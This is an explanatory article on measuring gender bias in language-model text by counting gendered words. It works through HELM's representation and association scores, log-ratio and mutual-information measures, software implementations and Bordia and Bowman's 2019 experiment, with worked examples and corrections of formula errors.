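# Measuring gender representation and gender-occupation associations in generated text by counting words

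## What is being counted, and what is it meant to reveal?

Counting words is one of the simplest ways to measure gender bias in a language model. A researcher has the model write many texts, counts the male and female words in them (such as "he", "mother" and "sons"), and measures the gap between the two totals, either across all the texts or only in those that mention a particular occupation. The method requires no access to the model's internals and no human judge to read the output, so it is easy to run on thousands of texts.

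A language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. Each response is called a generation. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of 30 models usually known as HELM, calls it a "completion". Given the prompt, the model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the text is complete. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same prompt can produce a story about a male surgeon on one run and a female surgeon on the next. Revealing the model's tendencies therefore takes many generations, such as a few thousand.

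### A pattern that no single text shows

Some output is harmful on its own. A slur, for example, does harm in the one text where it appears, and a tester can find it by reading that text. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with harm that exists only in aggregate, using the example "he was a doctor". The phrase is unobjectionable by itself, but a model may do harm if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when nothing in the context calls for it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 short stories about doctors for 1,000 different people, and 930 of the doctors are men. Each reader sees one unremarkable story, so the pattern is visible only to someone who collects all the stories.

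Most tests of harmful output look for patterns of this sort. Rauh and colleagues list 17 such benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and 13 of them concern aggregate harm, including a test of gender and occupation that the developers of GPT-3 used. Liang and colleagues similarly treat toxicity as a property of a single text and bias as a property of the whole distribution of texts. They found little bias on average when the 30 models they tested did ordinary tasks, but added that even low levels could cause non-trivial social harm. That caution is reasonable for a system that writes for many people, because even a slight bias is repeated many times.

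### Bias, accuracy and harm

Liang and colleagues define social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice", a phrase from a 2019 paper by Beukeboom and Burgers. This definition covers only which words a model uses for different groups and how regularly it does so, and leaves out causes, intentions and consequences. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, defines social bias more demandingly, as unequal treatment or outcomes that grow out of historical and structural imbalances of power. Counting pronouns cannot establish that history. The first definition suits counting because anyone who has the texts can check whether the asymmetry exists, though calling it a wrong requires a further argument.

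Unequal accuracy is a separate problem, and Liang and colleagues reserve the word "fairness" for it. In their tests, OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, predicted tweets in African American English markedly worse than tweets in White English (2.114 versus 1.506 bits per byte, where lower is better). This gap measures how well the model handles each variety of English, not whom it mentions in its own writing. A model could answer questions about women and men equally well and still make every surgeon in its stories a man. Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily bring less bias. On BBQ, a question-answering test built around stereotypes, the three most accurate models in the 2022 comparison were the only ones whose bias on ambiguous questions ran in the same direction as wider social prejudice.

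Researchers use different terms for how performance compares across groups. Rauh and colleagues call equal performance "capability fairness". Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, a review of 172 articles and frameworks, classify unequal performance under "quality-of-service harms", whereas Gallegos and colleagues include it in social bias. Readers who see a claim that a model is "less biased" therefore have to check which of these the claim is about.

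An asymmetry in words matters because it can cause representational harm. A system causes this harm when its output affects what people believe about a social group, and through those beliefs the group's standing in society. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, distinguish it from allocational harm, in which people unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, for instance in employment, finance or housing. One of their examples of representational harm is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. On their account, the search harms the standing of women as a group, and so harms all women, even if no particular woman loses a job because of it.

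Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate what a system does, such as produce a stereotyping sentence, from the effect of that act in the world. They place the harm in the effect, which is that the output helps to entrench an unjust ranking of social groups. Word counts measure only what the system does. Some effects cannot be measured by any analysis of output. For one of these, a reduced ability to take part in public debate, Corvi and colleagues point to studies of human behaviour over time. So when an audit (a study that prompts a model many times and measures a pattern across its generations) finds few female words, the harm still has to be inferred from that scarcity.

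### Erasure and stereotyping

Researchers use counts to look for two forms of representational harm. One is erasure, which Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2022) define in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* as a lack of adequate representation of a social group, whether or not anyone intended it. In generated text, erasure tends to follow from prompts that don't specify identity. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the diversity of model output, describes how models answer such prompts mostly with members of majority populations, which makes other groups statistically invisible. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) cites earlier work that found a similar pattern for women, who were under-represented in model-written news compared with human-written stories.

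Word counts detect the absence of a group better than its subordination. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of ageing in model-written stories, cites earlier research which found that stories with no specified identities often omit minoritised groups or place them in subordinate roles. Omitting a group lowers its count, but giving it a subordinate role does not, because "she" adds one to the female total whether it refers to a judge or to the judge's cleaner.

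Liang and colleagues pair erasure with over-representation. When a count covers only two groups, the same figures measure both, because one group's surplus is the other's shortfall. Shelby and colleagues treat erasure as the extreme of a scale that also includes milder over- and under-representation. On that view, a female share of 40 per cent would hardly count as erasure, but a share of 2 per cent might.

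Even a very low share does not show that a text has erased a group, because the text can leave the group out for good reason. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that erasure always involves a comparison with a better alternative, one that reflects the information the output ought to contain and reproduces less of some unjust pattern. A summary of a news article cannot erase a nationality that the article never mentioned. By the same reasoning, a summary of a report about two brothers does not erase women by mentioning only the brothers.

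Liu and colleagues also observe that researchers usually identify erasure as a systematic pattern, and they encourage attention to cases where one output is enough. Their example is a summary that ends "He then died in an officer-involved shooting", whose grammar hides who fired. The better alternative says that police officers shot and killed him. Both versions contain one male word, so a count of gendered words does not detect the erasure.

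Stereotypes, the other target, are overgeneralised beliefs about people based on the group they belong to. Gallegos and colleagues restrict the term to negative beliefs, while Corvi and colleagues include flattering and neutral ones. Researchers who count occupation words need the wider definition because they look for how regularly a gender is linked to an occupation, and it isn't insulting to describe a nurse as a woman or a mathematician as a man.

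That regularity is an unusual kind of stereotype. Corvi and colleagues analyse sentences that make explicit claims, such as "all members of this group have this trait". A story with a female nurse makes no claim about nurses or women, and the generalisation appears only when many stories are counted. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme deals with particular acts rather than distributions, and expect it would need some adaptation to cover distributions. Anyone who counts words therefore has to defend the step from finding that certain words occur together to concluding that the model stereotypes.

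Erasure and stereotyping also overlap. Dev and colleagues point out that the United States has fewer female surgeons than male ones, but it does have some. A model that calls every surgeon "he" both repeats a stereotype and erases those women. Katzman and colleagues found a similar overlap in software that labels pictures. They identified five ways of measuring unfairness and four representational harms, and each of the five could be used to measure all four harms. They conclude that nobody can infer from the method alone which harm its user meant to measure.

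### Three families of bias measure

Gallegos and colleagues sort measures of bias by what they take from the model. Embedding-based measures use vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words and sentences in a model, rather like coordinates on a map. A researcher can use them to check whether "doctor" is closer to "man" than to "woman". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a more recent survey, describes the same procedure with professions and gender pronouns. Probability-based measures use the model's estimates of which word comes next or fills a gap. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the first word of "___ is a doctor". Measures of generated text use only what the model writes. A researcher might request a hundred stories about doctors and count the male and female words in them. This group includes word counts, lists of hurtful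 words, and programs that rate the tone of a text.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers generally consider this last family the most reliable because it measures the model's actual output. The evidence against the alternatives is fairly strong. Several studies in the survey by Gallegos and colleagues found only weak or inconsistent relationships between bias in vectors and bias in the tasks people use a system for, and one of them, by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues in 2021, found no reliable correlation. Bias in probabilities also correlates only weakly with bias in those tasks. A tester can also count words even when a company provides only the finished text.

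Counts are closer than vectors to the behaviour people worry about, but that does not make them trustworthy by default. The same survey cites work in which the length of the generated text, or the randomness of word choice, changed the level of bias so much that one measure gave contradictory results on the same set of prompts. It also cites an argument that associations between words may be a poor proxy for unequal results in use.

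### From word vectors to generated text

Researchers were interested in gender and occupation before models could write fluent prose. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues raised the concern in a paper on word vectors titled "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?" A year later Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares the distances between gendered words and words for topics such as family and occupations. Garg and colleagues published another study of word vectors in 2018. In 2019 Bordia and Bowman turned to generated text and measured which words occur near gendered ones. OpenAI's developers tested GPT-3 for links between gender and occupation in 2020. HELM's 2022 scores were inspired by Bordia and Bowman's work, and its word lists drew partly on the 2016 and 2018 papers, so the counts use some of the same words as the vector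 studies.

The later studies in this history measure how often each gender appears in the text and what it appears alongside. Both measurements use gendered word lists, which are fixed lists of words that the researcher takes to signal a gender. Most studies use one male list and one female list. An occurrence count is the number of times words from one list appear in a set of generations. A co-occurrence count includes only the words that appear in the same generation as a target term, usually an occupation, or within a set distance of it.

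Text can have balanced gender representation and still associate an occupation with one gender. Suppose a model produces just two generations, "The engineer put on his coat" and "The woman paid and left". They contain one male word ("his") and one female word ("woman"), but the only gendered word that appears with "engineer" is male.

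## How do word counts become a representation score and an association score?

For HELM, Liang and colleagues defined a representation score, which they call "demographic representation", and an association score, which they call "stereotypical associations". The representation score is the distance between the observed shares of male and female words and a reference distribution, the shares that the researcher treats as unbiased. For the association score, they calculate the same distance for each of many target terms, such as "mathematician", using only the generations that contain that term, and then average the results.

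### From counts to a representation score

HELM's gendered word lists contain 20 words each. The female list has pronouns such as "she" and "herself", family words such as "mother" and "nieces", and general words such as "woman" and "girls". The male list consists mostly of their counterparts. A program counts the words from each list in everything a model has written for a task, such as answering a set of questions. Every occurrence counts, so a story that uses "he" nine times adds nine to the male total.

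The program then turns the two counts into shares:

male share = male count / (male count + female count)

female share = female count / (male count + female count)

Only listed words count at this step. A 500-word text with a single "she" and no other listed word scores 100 per cent female, the same as a text with 40 female words and no male ones.

The last step compares the shares with the reference distribution. Liang and colleagues use half and half, so a model has no bias on this measure if it mentions both genders equally often, though their definition also accepts other references. They measure the gap with the total variation distance. To compute it, one takes the difference between the observed share and the reference share for each group, ignores the sign, adds up the differences and halves the sum:

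representation score = ½ × ( |male share − ½| + |female share − ½| )

Liang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with four invented generations. The table paraphrases them and lists the gendered words in each.

| Generation | Male words | Female words | Contains "mathematician"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician goes outside and leaves a door open | his, he | none | yes |
| A mathematician wins the Fields Medal | his | none | yes |
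| Students wait for a mathematician's lecture | none | her | yes |
| A family plays soccer | father, son | daughter | no |
| **Total** | **5** | **2** | |

Five of the seven gendered words are male, a share of 0.714, and two are female, a share of 0.286. Each share differs from one half by 0.214. The two differences add up to 0.429, and the representation score is half of that, 0.214.

The formula printed with this example contains a mistake. It has a 0.5 in front of the brackets, which halves the whole sum, and a second 0.5 inside them, which halves the male difference again. The second 0.5 makes every score a quarter too low, so the formula gives 0.161 here instead of the printed 0.214. The extra 0.5 doesn't appear in the formal definition in the paper's appendix, or in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024), a survey that restates the measure.

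### What a given score means

With two groups, the score equals the distance between the male share and 0.5. The male and female shares sum to 1, so if one is 0.214 above 0.5, the other is 0.214 below it. Adding the two differences counts the same gap twice, so the formula halves the sum.

The score is also the fraction of gendered words that would have to change gender to balance the text. If a model writes 1,000 gendered words and 700 are male, its score is 0.2, because changing 200 of the male words to female ones would leave 500 of each.

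The highest possible score is 0.5, which a model gets if all its gendered words are of one gender. Total variation distance can reach 1, but only when the two distributions don't overlap, and a text that mentions only men still overlaps by half with a reference split equally between men and women. For k groups with equal reference shares, the maximum is (k − 1)/k. Liang and colleagues also compute scores for race, using lists of surnames for three groups, so the maximum there is two thirds. Because 0.5 is the worst possible score for gender but not for race, the two scales are not directly comparable.

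| Score | Shares of the two genders | Words of the more frequent gender for each word of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 55% and 45% | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 60% and 40% | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 70% and 30% | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 3 |
| 0.30 | 80% and 20% | 4 |
| 0.40 | 90% and 10% | 9 |
| 0.45 | 95% and 5% | 19 |
| 0.50 | 100% and 0% | no words of the other gender |

A difference of 0.05 in score between two models can mean a small or large difference in the ratio, depending on where on the scale it occurs. Going from 0 to 0.05 raises the ratio from 1 to about 1.2, whereas going from 0.40 to 0.45 raises it from 9 to 19.

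Doan and colleagues ran Meta's LLaMA-2 on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into a search engine, and counted 3,257 male words and 2,464 female ones. Male words made up 57 per cent of the total, or roughly four for every three female words, which gives a score of about 0.069. They call this a slight bias, but that is their judgement, because the formula has no threshold separating slight bias from serious bias.

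### From representation to association

The association score changes the procedure in two ways. For a given target term, the program counts gendered words only in generations where the term appears at least once, and skips all the others. It then converts these co-occurrence counts into shares and takes the distance from half and half, exactly as before. After doing this for every term on a list, it averages the results:

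association score = sum of the scores of all target terms / number of target terms

In the example, the sentence about the family isn't counted because it doesn't mention a mathematician. The other three contain three male words and one female word, so the male share is 0.75 and the score for "mathematician" is 0.25. If the list had only one other term, "nurse", and its score was 0.45, the model's association score would be 0.35.

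Liang and colleagues use a list of professions and a list of adjectives, such as "assertive", "submissive" and "tidy". An "association score" may therefore measure associations with personality traits rather than occupations, so readers have to check which list a study used.

An average cannot be higher than its highest component, so the association score for two genders also has a maximum of 0.5. Doan and colleagues give the formula for this maximum but then report an association score of 0.8556 for LLaMA-2, which is impossible on this scale, and take it as evidence of substantial bias. Perhaps someone forgot to halve the sum, in which case the true score would be about 0.43, or 93 per cent of one gender on average. They give no counts alongside the figure to check this guess, so the figure is not usable as evidence about LLaMA-2.

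### What counts as occurring together

The filter works on whole generations, and several consequences follow from that.

The target term has to appear in the model's own text. If the prompt asks for a story about a mathematician and the model writes one that begins "She had always loved numbers" but never uses the word "mathematician", the story adds nothing to the score for that word. The measure suits tasks in which models name occupations themselves. When the prompt names the occupation, the measure can discard many of the relevant texts.

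Once the term appears, every gendered word in the generation counts in full, however far it is from the term. In a 600-word story that mentions a mathematician in the first line, a "he" in the last line that refers to a bus driver counts as much as a "he" right next to "mathematician". Including distant words helps because writers often name an occupation once and use only pronouns afterwards, and a count restricted to the nearest words would miss most of those pronouns. But longer texts tend to contain more people, so there is less reason to assume that their gendered words describe the person with the occupation.

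One gendered word can also count towards several occupations. In "The doctor handed his notes to the nurse", "his" adds one to the male counts for both "doctor" and "nurse". A model that wrote many hospital scenes with male doctors could therefore produce a male association for nurses without describing any nurse as a man.

Long texts have more influence than short ones because the program adds up words, not stories. Suppose a model writes ten stories about mathematicians. Nine are short stories about women, with two female words each. The tenth is a long story about a man, with 42 male words. The totals are 42 male and 18 female words, so 70 per cent of the gendered words are male and the score is 0.2, even though nine of the ten mathematicians are women. Measuring how often a model makes a mathematician a woman would require classifying each story by the mathematician's gender and then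 counting the stories.

The average over target terms, by contrast, gives each term the same weight, whether it is common or rare. Suppose "doctor" occurs alongside 10,000 gendered words, evenly split, and "astronomer" alongside only two, both male. Their scores are 0 and 0.5, and the average is 0.25, the same as if both occupations had three male words for every female one. Pooling all 10,002 words would have given a score close to zero. Equal weights are defensible, since otherwise a few common occupations would determine the result and a strong stereotype about a less common one would barely affect it. But equal weights also let a rare occupation change the average substantially because of a few words, which may be there by chance.

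### Neither score shows the direction

Suppose the model in the mathematician example had swapped every gendered word for its counterpart, writing "she" for "he", "father" for "mother" and so on. There would be two male and five female words instead of five male and two female. Each share would still be 0.214 away from a half, so the representation score would be the same, and the score for "mathematician" would stay at 0.25. A representation score of 0.214 therefore shows that one gender's words are more common, but not which gender's.

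A researcher can easily fix this for the representation score by publishing the male share next to it. The association score is harder to fix because it combines many occupations, which may lean toward different genders. The table below gives the scores of six imaginary models that write only about engineers and nurses, with the same number of gendered words for each.

| Male share, engineers | Male share, nurses | Representation score | Association score |
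|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model with male engineers and female nurses gets the same two scores as the one with female engineers and male nurses, although the first repeats a familiar stereotype and the second reverses it. Liang and colleagues call the association score "stereotypical associations", but the formula doesn't specify which association is the stereotype. It measures how far the texts about each occupation are from an even split, in either direction.

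Keeping the plus and minus signs would not solve this. In the stereotyped model, engineers would score +0.4 and nurses −0.4, so the average would be zero, as if the model had no associations. Ignoring the signs prevents this cancellation. To see the direction of each association, a reader needs the male share for each occupation, not just an average.

### The base rate is part of the association score

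The base rate is the overall share of male or female words among the gendered words in a model's text, whatever the topic. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's gendered words are male on every topic, so that its texts about engineers and its texts about nurses are both 70 per cent male. Each occupation gets a score of 0.2, and the association score is therefore also 0.2, even though the occupation makes no difference to the model's choice of words. The model writes about men more often than women in general, and this tendency is counted in every occupation's score.

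The score can also miss an association that exists. Suppose the same model's texts about nurses contain equal numbers of male and female words, while 70 per cent of the gendered words in the rest of its output are still male. The score for "nurse" is 0, the best possible result. But female words make up 50 per cent of the gendered words in the nurse texts and only 30 per cent elsewhere, so the model does associate nurses with women, relative to the rest of its output.

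The mathematician example has the same problem. With "mathematician" in the text, 75 per cent of the gendered words are male, which gives the score of 0.25. But 71 per cent are male across all four sentences. The difference is less than four percentage points, and most of the apparent link between mathematicians and men was already there in the overall count. (Seven words are of course far too few to conclude anything about a real model.)

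Checking whether the association score exceeds the representation score can miss a strong link between gender and occupation, as the last two rows of the table show. A model that uses 70 per cent male words for both occupations has no such link, while a model that uses 90 per cent for engineers and 50 per cent for nurses has a strong one. Both models have a representation score of 0.2 and an association score of 0.2.

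How serious this is depends on the purpose of the measurement. Liang and colleagues define the association as a departure from equal rates, and by that definition the score is correct. Someone who asks for a story about an engineer is more likely to get a man, and it makes little difference to that person whether the model also favors men in stories about nurses. The score is misleading when a researcher uses it to explain the skew, for example by concluding that the model has learned a stereotype about engineers. That conclusion requires comparing the texts about engineers with the model's other texts, for example by using the base rate as the reference instead of an even split.

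### The scores in software

Researchers rarely program these measures from scratch. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which developed HELM, publishes the code, and its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Metrics*, describes the same steps as the paper. The user chooses representation or associations, gender or race, and, for associations, professions or adjectives. A version for Chinese keeps most of the code but divides text into words differently, since written Chinese has no spaces between words. HELM is no longer under full development and entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to the project's overview page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The scores are still available in other packages, which differ in ways that affect the results.

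LangFair is an open-source package from CVS Health, an American healthcare company, for testing models on the prompts of a particular application. It adapts HELM's code for the association score and returns a single number. The default target terms are adjectives, according to CVS Health's reference page *langfair.metrics.stereotype.metrics.associations.StereotypicalAssociations*, so a user who wants to measure occupations has to select "profession". Users can also supply their own gendered word lists and target terms. This suits a company that wants to test only medical occupations, for example, but two LangFair scores are comparable only if both users had the same lists.

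FairLangProc, a package from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, stops at an earlier step and returns only the number of words for each gender, in total or for each target term. The accompanying paper, *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), defines both measures as counts and describes converting them into shares and comparing them with a reference as optional later steps. Users who want a score have to calculate it themselves, but the counts show which gender's words are more frequent, which the score does not, and users can compare them with any base rate. The online documentation, FairLangProc's *Metrics*, also has a misprint, repeating the formula for representation where the one for association should be. The paper has the right formula, and the code follows it.

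The counts also depend on how a program recognises words. FairLangProc's source code converts the text to lower case, splits it at the spaces and looks for exact matches. Punctuation stays attached to the word before it, so "mathematician" does not match "mathematician," with a comma. In the third of HELM's four sentences, a comma follows "mathematician", and in the fourth, commas follow "father" and "son". With HELM's word lists, FairLangProc would therefore count three male and two female words overall, and three male and no female words alongside "mathematician".

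| | Male and female words, counted by hand | Score | Male and female words, split at spaces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 5 and 2 | 0.214 | 3 and 2 | 0.10 |
| Sentences with "mathematician" | 3 and 1 | 0.25 | 3 and 0 | 0.50 |

Three commas cut the representation score by more than half and double the association score to its maximum. The effect would be smaller in a large collection of texts, because most gendered words are pronouns in the middle of a sentence. But it might not cancel out, because words that often end a clause, such as "him", would be missed more often than words such as "his", which usually have a noun after them.

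The same code can't find an occupation of more than one word, such as "software engineer", because it splits the text at spaces. It also misses "CEO" if the user enters it in capitals, because it converts the text to lower case but not the user's list. Users can avoid these errors by removing punctuation from the texts beforehand and entering target terms as single words in lower case.

### Occupations that never occur with a gendered word

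Some target terms never appear in a model's output, or appear only in texts without gendered words. Both counts are then zero, so the shares are zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The formula in HELM's paper divides by the number of terms on the list and does not cover this case.

A program must either leave out occupations that never occur with gendered words or assign them a score, and this choice can affect the association score more than the model's behaviour does. Suppose a list has 100 occupations, of which 20 occur with gendered words, and each of the 20 has a score of 0.3. If the program leaves out the other 80, the association score is 0.3. If it gives them a score of zero, the average falls to 0.06. A reader would take the first figure as a split of 80 to 20 and the second as a split of 56 to 44, although the model's texts are the same. Leaving the occupations out seems better,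 because a score of zero means that the gendered words are perfectly balanced, and there is no evidence of that for these occupations. But the score then covers only a fifth of the list, and two models' scores may be averages over different occupations.

Stanford CRFM's documentation of the HELM code gives the result of both measures as an optional number, meaning that the program may return no score, for instance when there is nothing to count. It does not specify whether a single term without co-occurrences is left out of the average or counted as zero. CVS Health's documentation of LangFair describes the result as an ordinary number and does not mention this case either. Anyone who compares association scores from the two programs would need to check the code or publish the number of target terms that contributed to each average.

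FairLangProc leaves the decision to the user, since it returns a zero for each gender and computes no average. The package's own example looks for the target term "baking" in the sentence "My aunt is baking, do you want to try?" The program misses the term because of the comma after it, and returns 0 male and 0 female words. A user calculating a score from these counts would have to recognise that the zeros come from a failed match and not from a text without women.

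## What changes when only nearby words count?

HELM's association score counts every gendered word in a generation that mentions the occupation, however far apart the two are. A stricter method counts only words within a context window, a set number of words on each side of a given word. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (Bordia and Bowman, 2019) applied this method to text written by language models three years before HELM. Its main results use a window of ten words on each side.

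Bordia and Bowman's slides on the work illustrate the method with a newspaper passage about a man who "went to medical school and trained as a doctor". The window around this "doctor" contains "he" twice, both times referring to the doctor. In the next sentence he meets Joan, "an operating theatre nurse". The window around "nurse" includes an earlier "he" and no other gendered word, so the count for "nurse" is one male word and no female ones, although Joan is a woman. Elsewhere in the passage, "the late doctor's son" puts a male word almost next to "doctor", and would do so even if the doctor were a woman. A window excludes the bus driver at the far end of a story, but it doesn't identify whom a nearby word describes.

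### Equal weights and decaying weights

In the fixed window, each of the 20 surrounding words has a weight of 5 per cent, and words further away have none. Bordia and Bowman tried sizes between 5 and 15 and settled on 10. They explain that a small window gives more focused information about the word itself, while a large one captures the topic of the passage.

Bordia and Bowman's second version, which they call an infinite context, has no cutoff. The word next to the target has a weight of 5 per cent, and each further word has 0.95 times the weight of the one before it. A gendered word ten places away therefore has a weight of about 3.2 per cent, and one 50 places away about 0.4 per cent. Although near words count more, this context is much wider than the fixed window, since about 60 per cent of the total weight lies more than ten words away.

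### The log-ratio score

The counts from the window go into a log-ratio score, the logarithm of how much more often a word appears near female words than near male words. Suppose a corpus (a collection of text) of 100,000 words contains 700 male and 300 female words, and "engineer" occurs near 14 male words and 6 female ones. The simplest version of the score uses these two counts directly:

raw log ratio = log(6 / 14) = −0.85

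A score of 0 means that the two counts are equal, a positive score means more female words, and a negative score means more male words. The scores are natural logarithms, which makes the scale symmetrical, so a ratio of two to one gives +0.69 or −0.69 and three to one gives +1.10 or −1.10. With 14 female and 6 male words, the score would be +0.85. The sign of a single word's score shows which gender is more common, which HELM's score (0.2 for the same counts) does not.

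The scale has no maximum, and a word that occurs near words for only one gender has no finite score, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. The usual remedy is smoothing, or adding a small amount to every count. Bordia, Wang and colleagues listed smoothing as future work on an earlier poster about the project.

### Taking out the base rate

Like HELM's association score, the raw log ratio includes the base rate. Male words make up 70 per cent of the gendered words near "engineer" and 70 per cent of those in the whole corpus, so the score of −0.85 comes entirely from the base rate.

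Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, reported the two things separately. Their raw co-occurrence bias uses the counts as they are. Their conditional co-occurrence bias first divides each count by the number of words of that gender in the whole text. For "engineer", that is 6 out of 300 for the female words and 14 out of 700 for the male ones:

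conditional log ratio = log( (6/300) / (14/700) ) = log(0.02 / 0.02) = 0

"Engineer" appears near 2 per cent of the male words and 2 per cent of the female words, so the association disappears. Qian and colleagues also report the ratio of male to female words, here 700/300 or 2.33. Its logarithm, 0.85, is the difference between the raw and conditional scores. The difference equals the logarithm of this ratio for any word in any corpus, so a reader who has the ratio and one of a word's scores can work out the other.

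They argue that the ratio can also count as a form of bias, since it shows that a text mentions one gender more often than the other. Dividing by the ratio hides this imbalance, so the conditional score should be reported with the ratio.

Qian and colleagues put the male count on top of the fraction and then drop the sign, so they would report the raw score as 0.85. They average the scores of all gender-neutral words, and as with HELM's scores, the average does not show direction. To exclude chance effects, they leave out words that occur 20 times or fewer with gendered words, so they would leave out "engineer", which has exactly 20.

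### The same comparison through mutual information

A third score uses pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of the association between two words. It divides how often the words occur together by how often they would if they occurred independently, then takes the logarithm. The result is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, calculate this measure for an occupation and the female words, then subtract its value for the occupation and the male words.

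Suppose "engineer" occurs 50 times in the corpus of 100,000 words. With ten words on each side, the windows cover 1,000 places. Male words make up 0.7 per cent of the corpus and female words 0.3 per cent, so we would expect 7 male words and 3 female words in those places by chance. The actual counts are 14 and 6, both twice as high, perhaps because text about engineers often refers to them with pronouns. The mutual information is log 2, or 0.69, for each gender. The difference is 0, which means that "engineer" is equally associated with male and female words.

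The subtraction also removes the overall frequency of "engineer", because it appears in both halves. This leaves the logarithm of how likely the occupation is to appear near a female word divided by how likely it is to appear near a male word. The conditional score of Qian and colleagues is nearly the same, but they divide by the number of gendered words, whereas Valentini and colleagues divide by the number of words surrounding those words. The two results differ only if words of one gender have more counted neighbours on average, for example because the other gender's words occur more often in very short texts.

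In English Wikipedia articles from 2014, Valentini and colleagues found a score of 1.32 for "nurse", meaning the word was 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. The ratio of female to male words near "nurse" also depends on how common each group is in the corpus. In a corpus with 700 male and 300 female words, a score of 1.32 would correspond to about 1.6 female words per male word near "nurse", not 3.7.

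Across a list of occupations, the scores correlated at 0.69 with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. Two kinds of word vectors trained on the same articles each reached 0.71. Counting neighbouring words therefore did about as well as using vectors on this test, and a reader can trace the counts to particular passages. Valentini and colleagues also give a confidence interval for the score, which the earlier studies do not.

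### A problem in the original formula

Bordia and Bowman define their score as log( P(w|f) / P(w|m) ), where w is the word of interest, f stands for the female words and m for the male ones. They describe P(w|g) as the probability that w occurs in context with words of gender g, and print this formula for it:

P(w|g) = [ c(w,g) / Σ c(wᵢ,g) ] / [ c(g) / Σ c(wᵢ) ]

Here c(w,g) is the number of times w occurs near words of gender g, c(g) is the number of words of that gender, and Σ is a sum over all words. Read literally, the first bracket is w's share of all the words near words of gender g. This conditional probability already accounts for one gender being more common. The second bracket is the base rate of gender g, so the formula seems to correct for it twice.

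Suppose every gendered word in the invented corpus has 20 counted neighbours. The 700 male words then have 14,000 neighbours, of which 14 are "engineer", and the 300 female words have 6,000, of which 6 are "engineer". The first bracket is 0.001 for both genders, so the score should be 0. But the formula divides by 0.007 for the male words and by 0.003 for the female ones, which gives 0.143 and 0.333. The female figure is 2.33 times the male one, so "engineer" scores +0.85, as if it were a strongly female word.

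| Score for "engineer" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log ratio | log(6 / 14) | −0.85 |
| Conditional log ratio | log(0.02 / 0.02) | 0 |
| Difference in mutual information | 0.69 − 0.69 | 0 |
| Bordia and Bowman's formula, read literally | log(0.333 / 0.143) | +0.85 |

Bordia and Bowman probably did not intend the literal reading. If the sum in the first bracket covers the neighbours of both genders, it is the same for male and female words and cancels out, and the score is 0, like the conditional one. Their remarks on a window of unlimited size also count against the literal reading. In such a window, every "doctor" and every "nurse" would co-occur with all the gendered words in the corpus, and they state that both words would score 0. The conditional score is 0 in that case, but the literal formula gives +0.85 in the invented corpus and 0 only in a corpus with equal numbers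 of male and female words.

The ambiguity affects only some of the results. Within one corpus, any two versions in the table differ by the same amount for every word. This constant shift changes the average size of the scores, but not their spread or their correlation with scores from another text.

### Bordia and Bowman's experiment

Bordia and Bowman trained small recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and have largely been replaced by later designs. They trained one on each of three corpora: Penn Treebank, which is mostly news; WikiText-2, which comes from Wikipedia; and a sample of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each model generated about a million words from 2,000 random starting points. The text was barely coherent, with one model describing a woman "put on her own machine to raise money for her own wedding".

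They scored all the words in the training text and the generated text except gendered words and very common ones such as "the", so occupations are only a small part of the results. "Wife", for example, leaned male in the Wikipedia text, with a score of −0.92, presumably because it so often follows "his".

To compare the two sets of scores, Bordia and Bowman fitted a straight line that predicts a word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text. The slope, which they call beta, is the expected difference between the generated-text scores of two words whose training scores differ by 1. These are the results for the fixed window, before any attempt to reduce bias.

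| Corpus | Mean absolute score, training text | Mean absolute score, generated text | Spread (standard deviation), training text | Spread, generated text | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.83 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

Bordia and Bowman take a slope above 1 to mean that the model amplifies the bias in its training text, and a slope below 1 to mean that the model reduces it. By that interpretation, the first model removed 60 per cent of the bias, but the mean absolute score on the same corpus fell by only 11 per cent, from 0.83 to 0.74.

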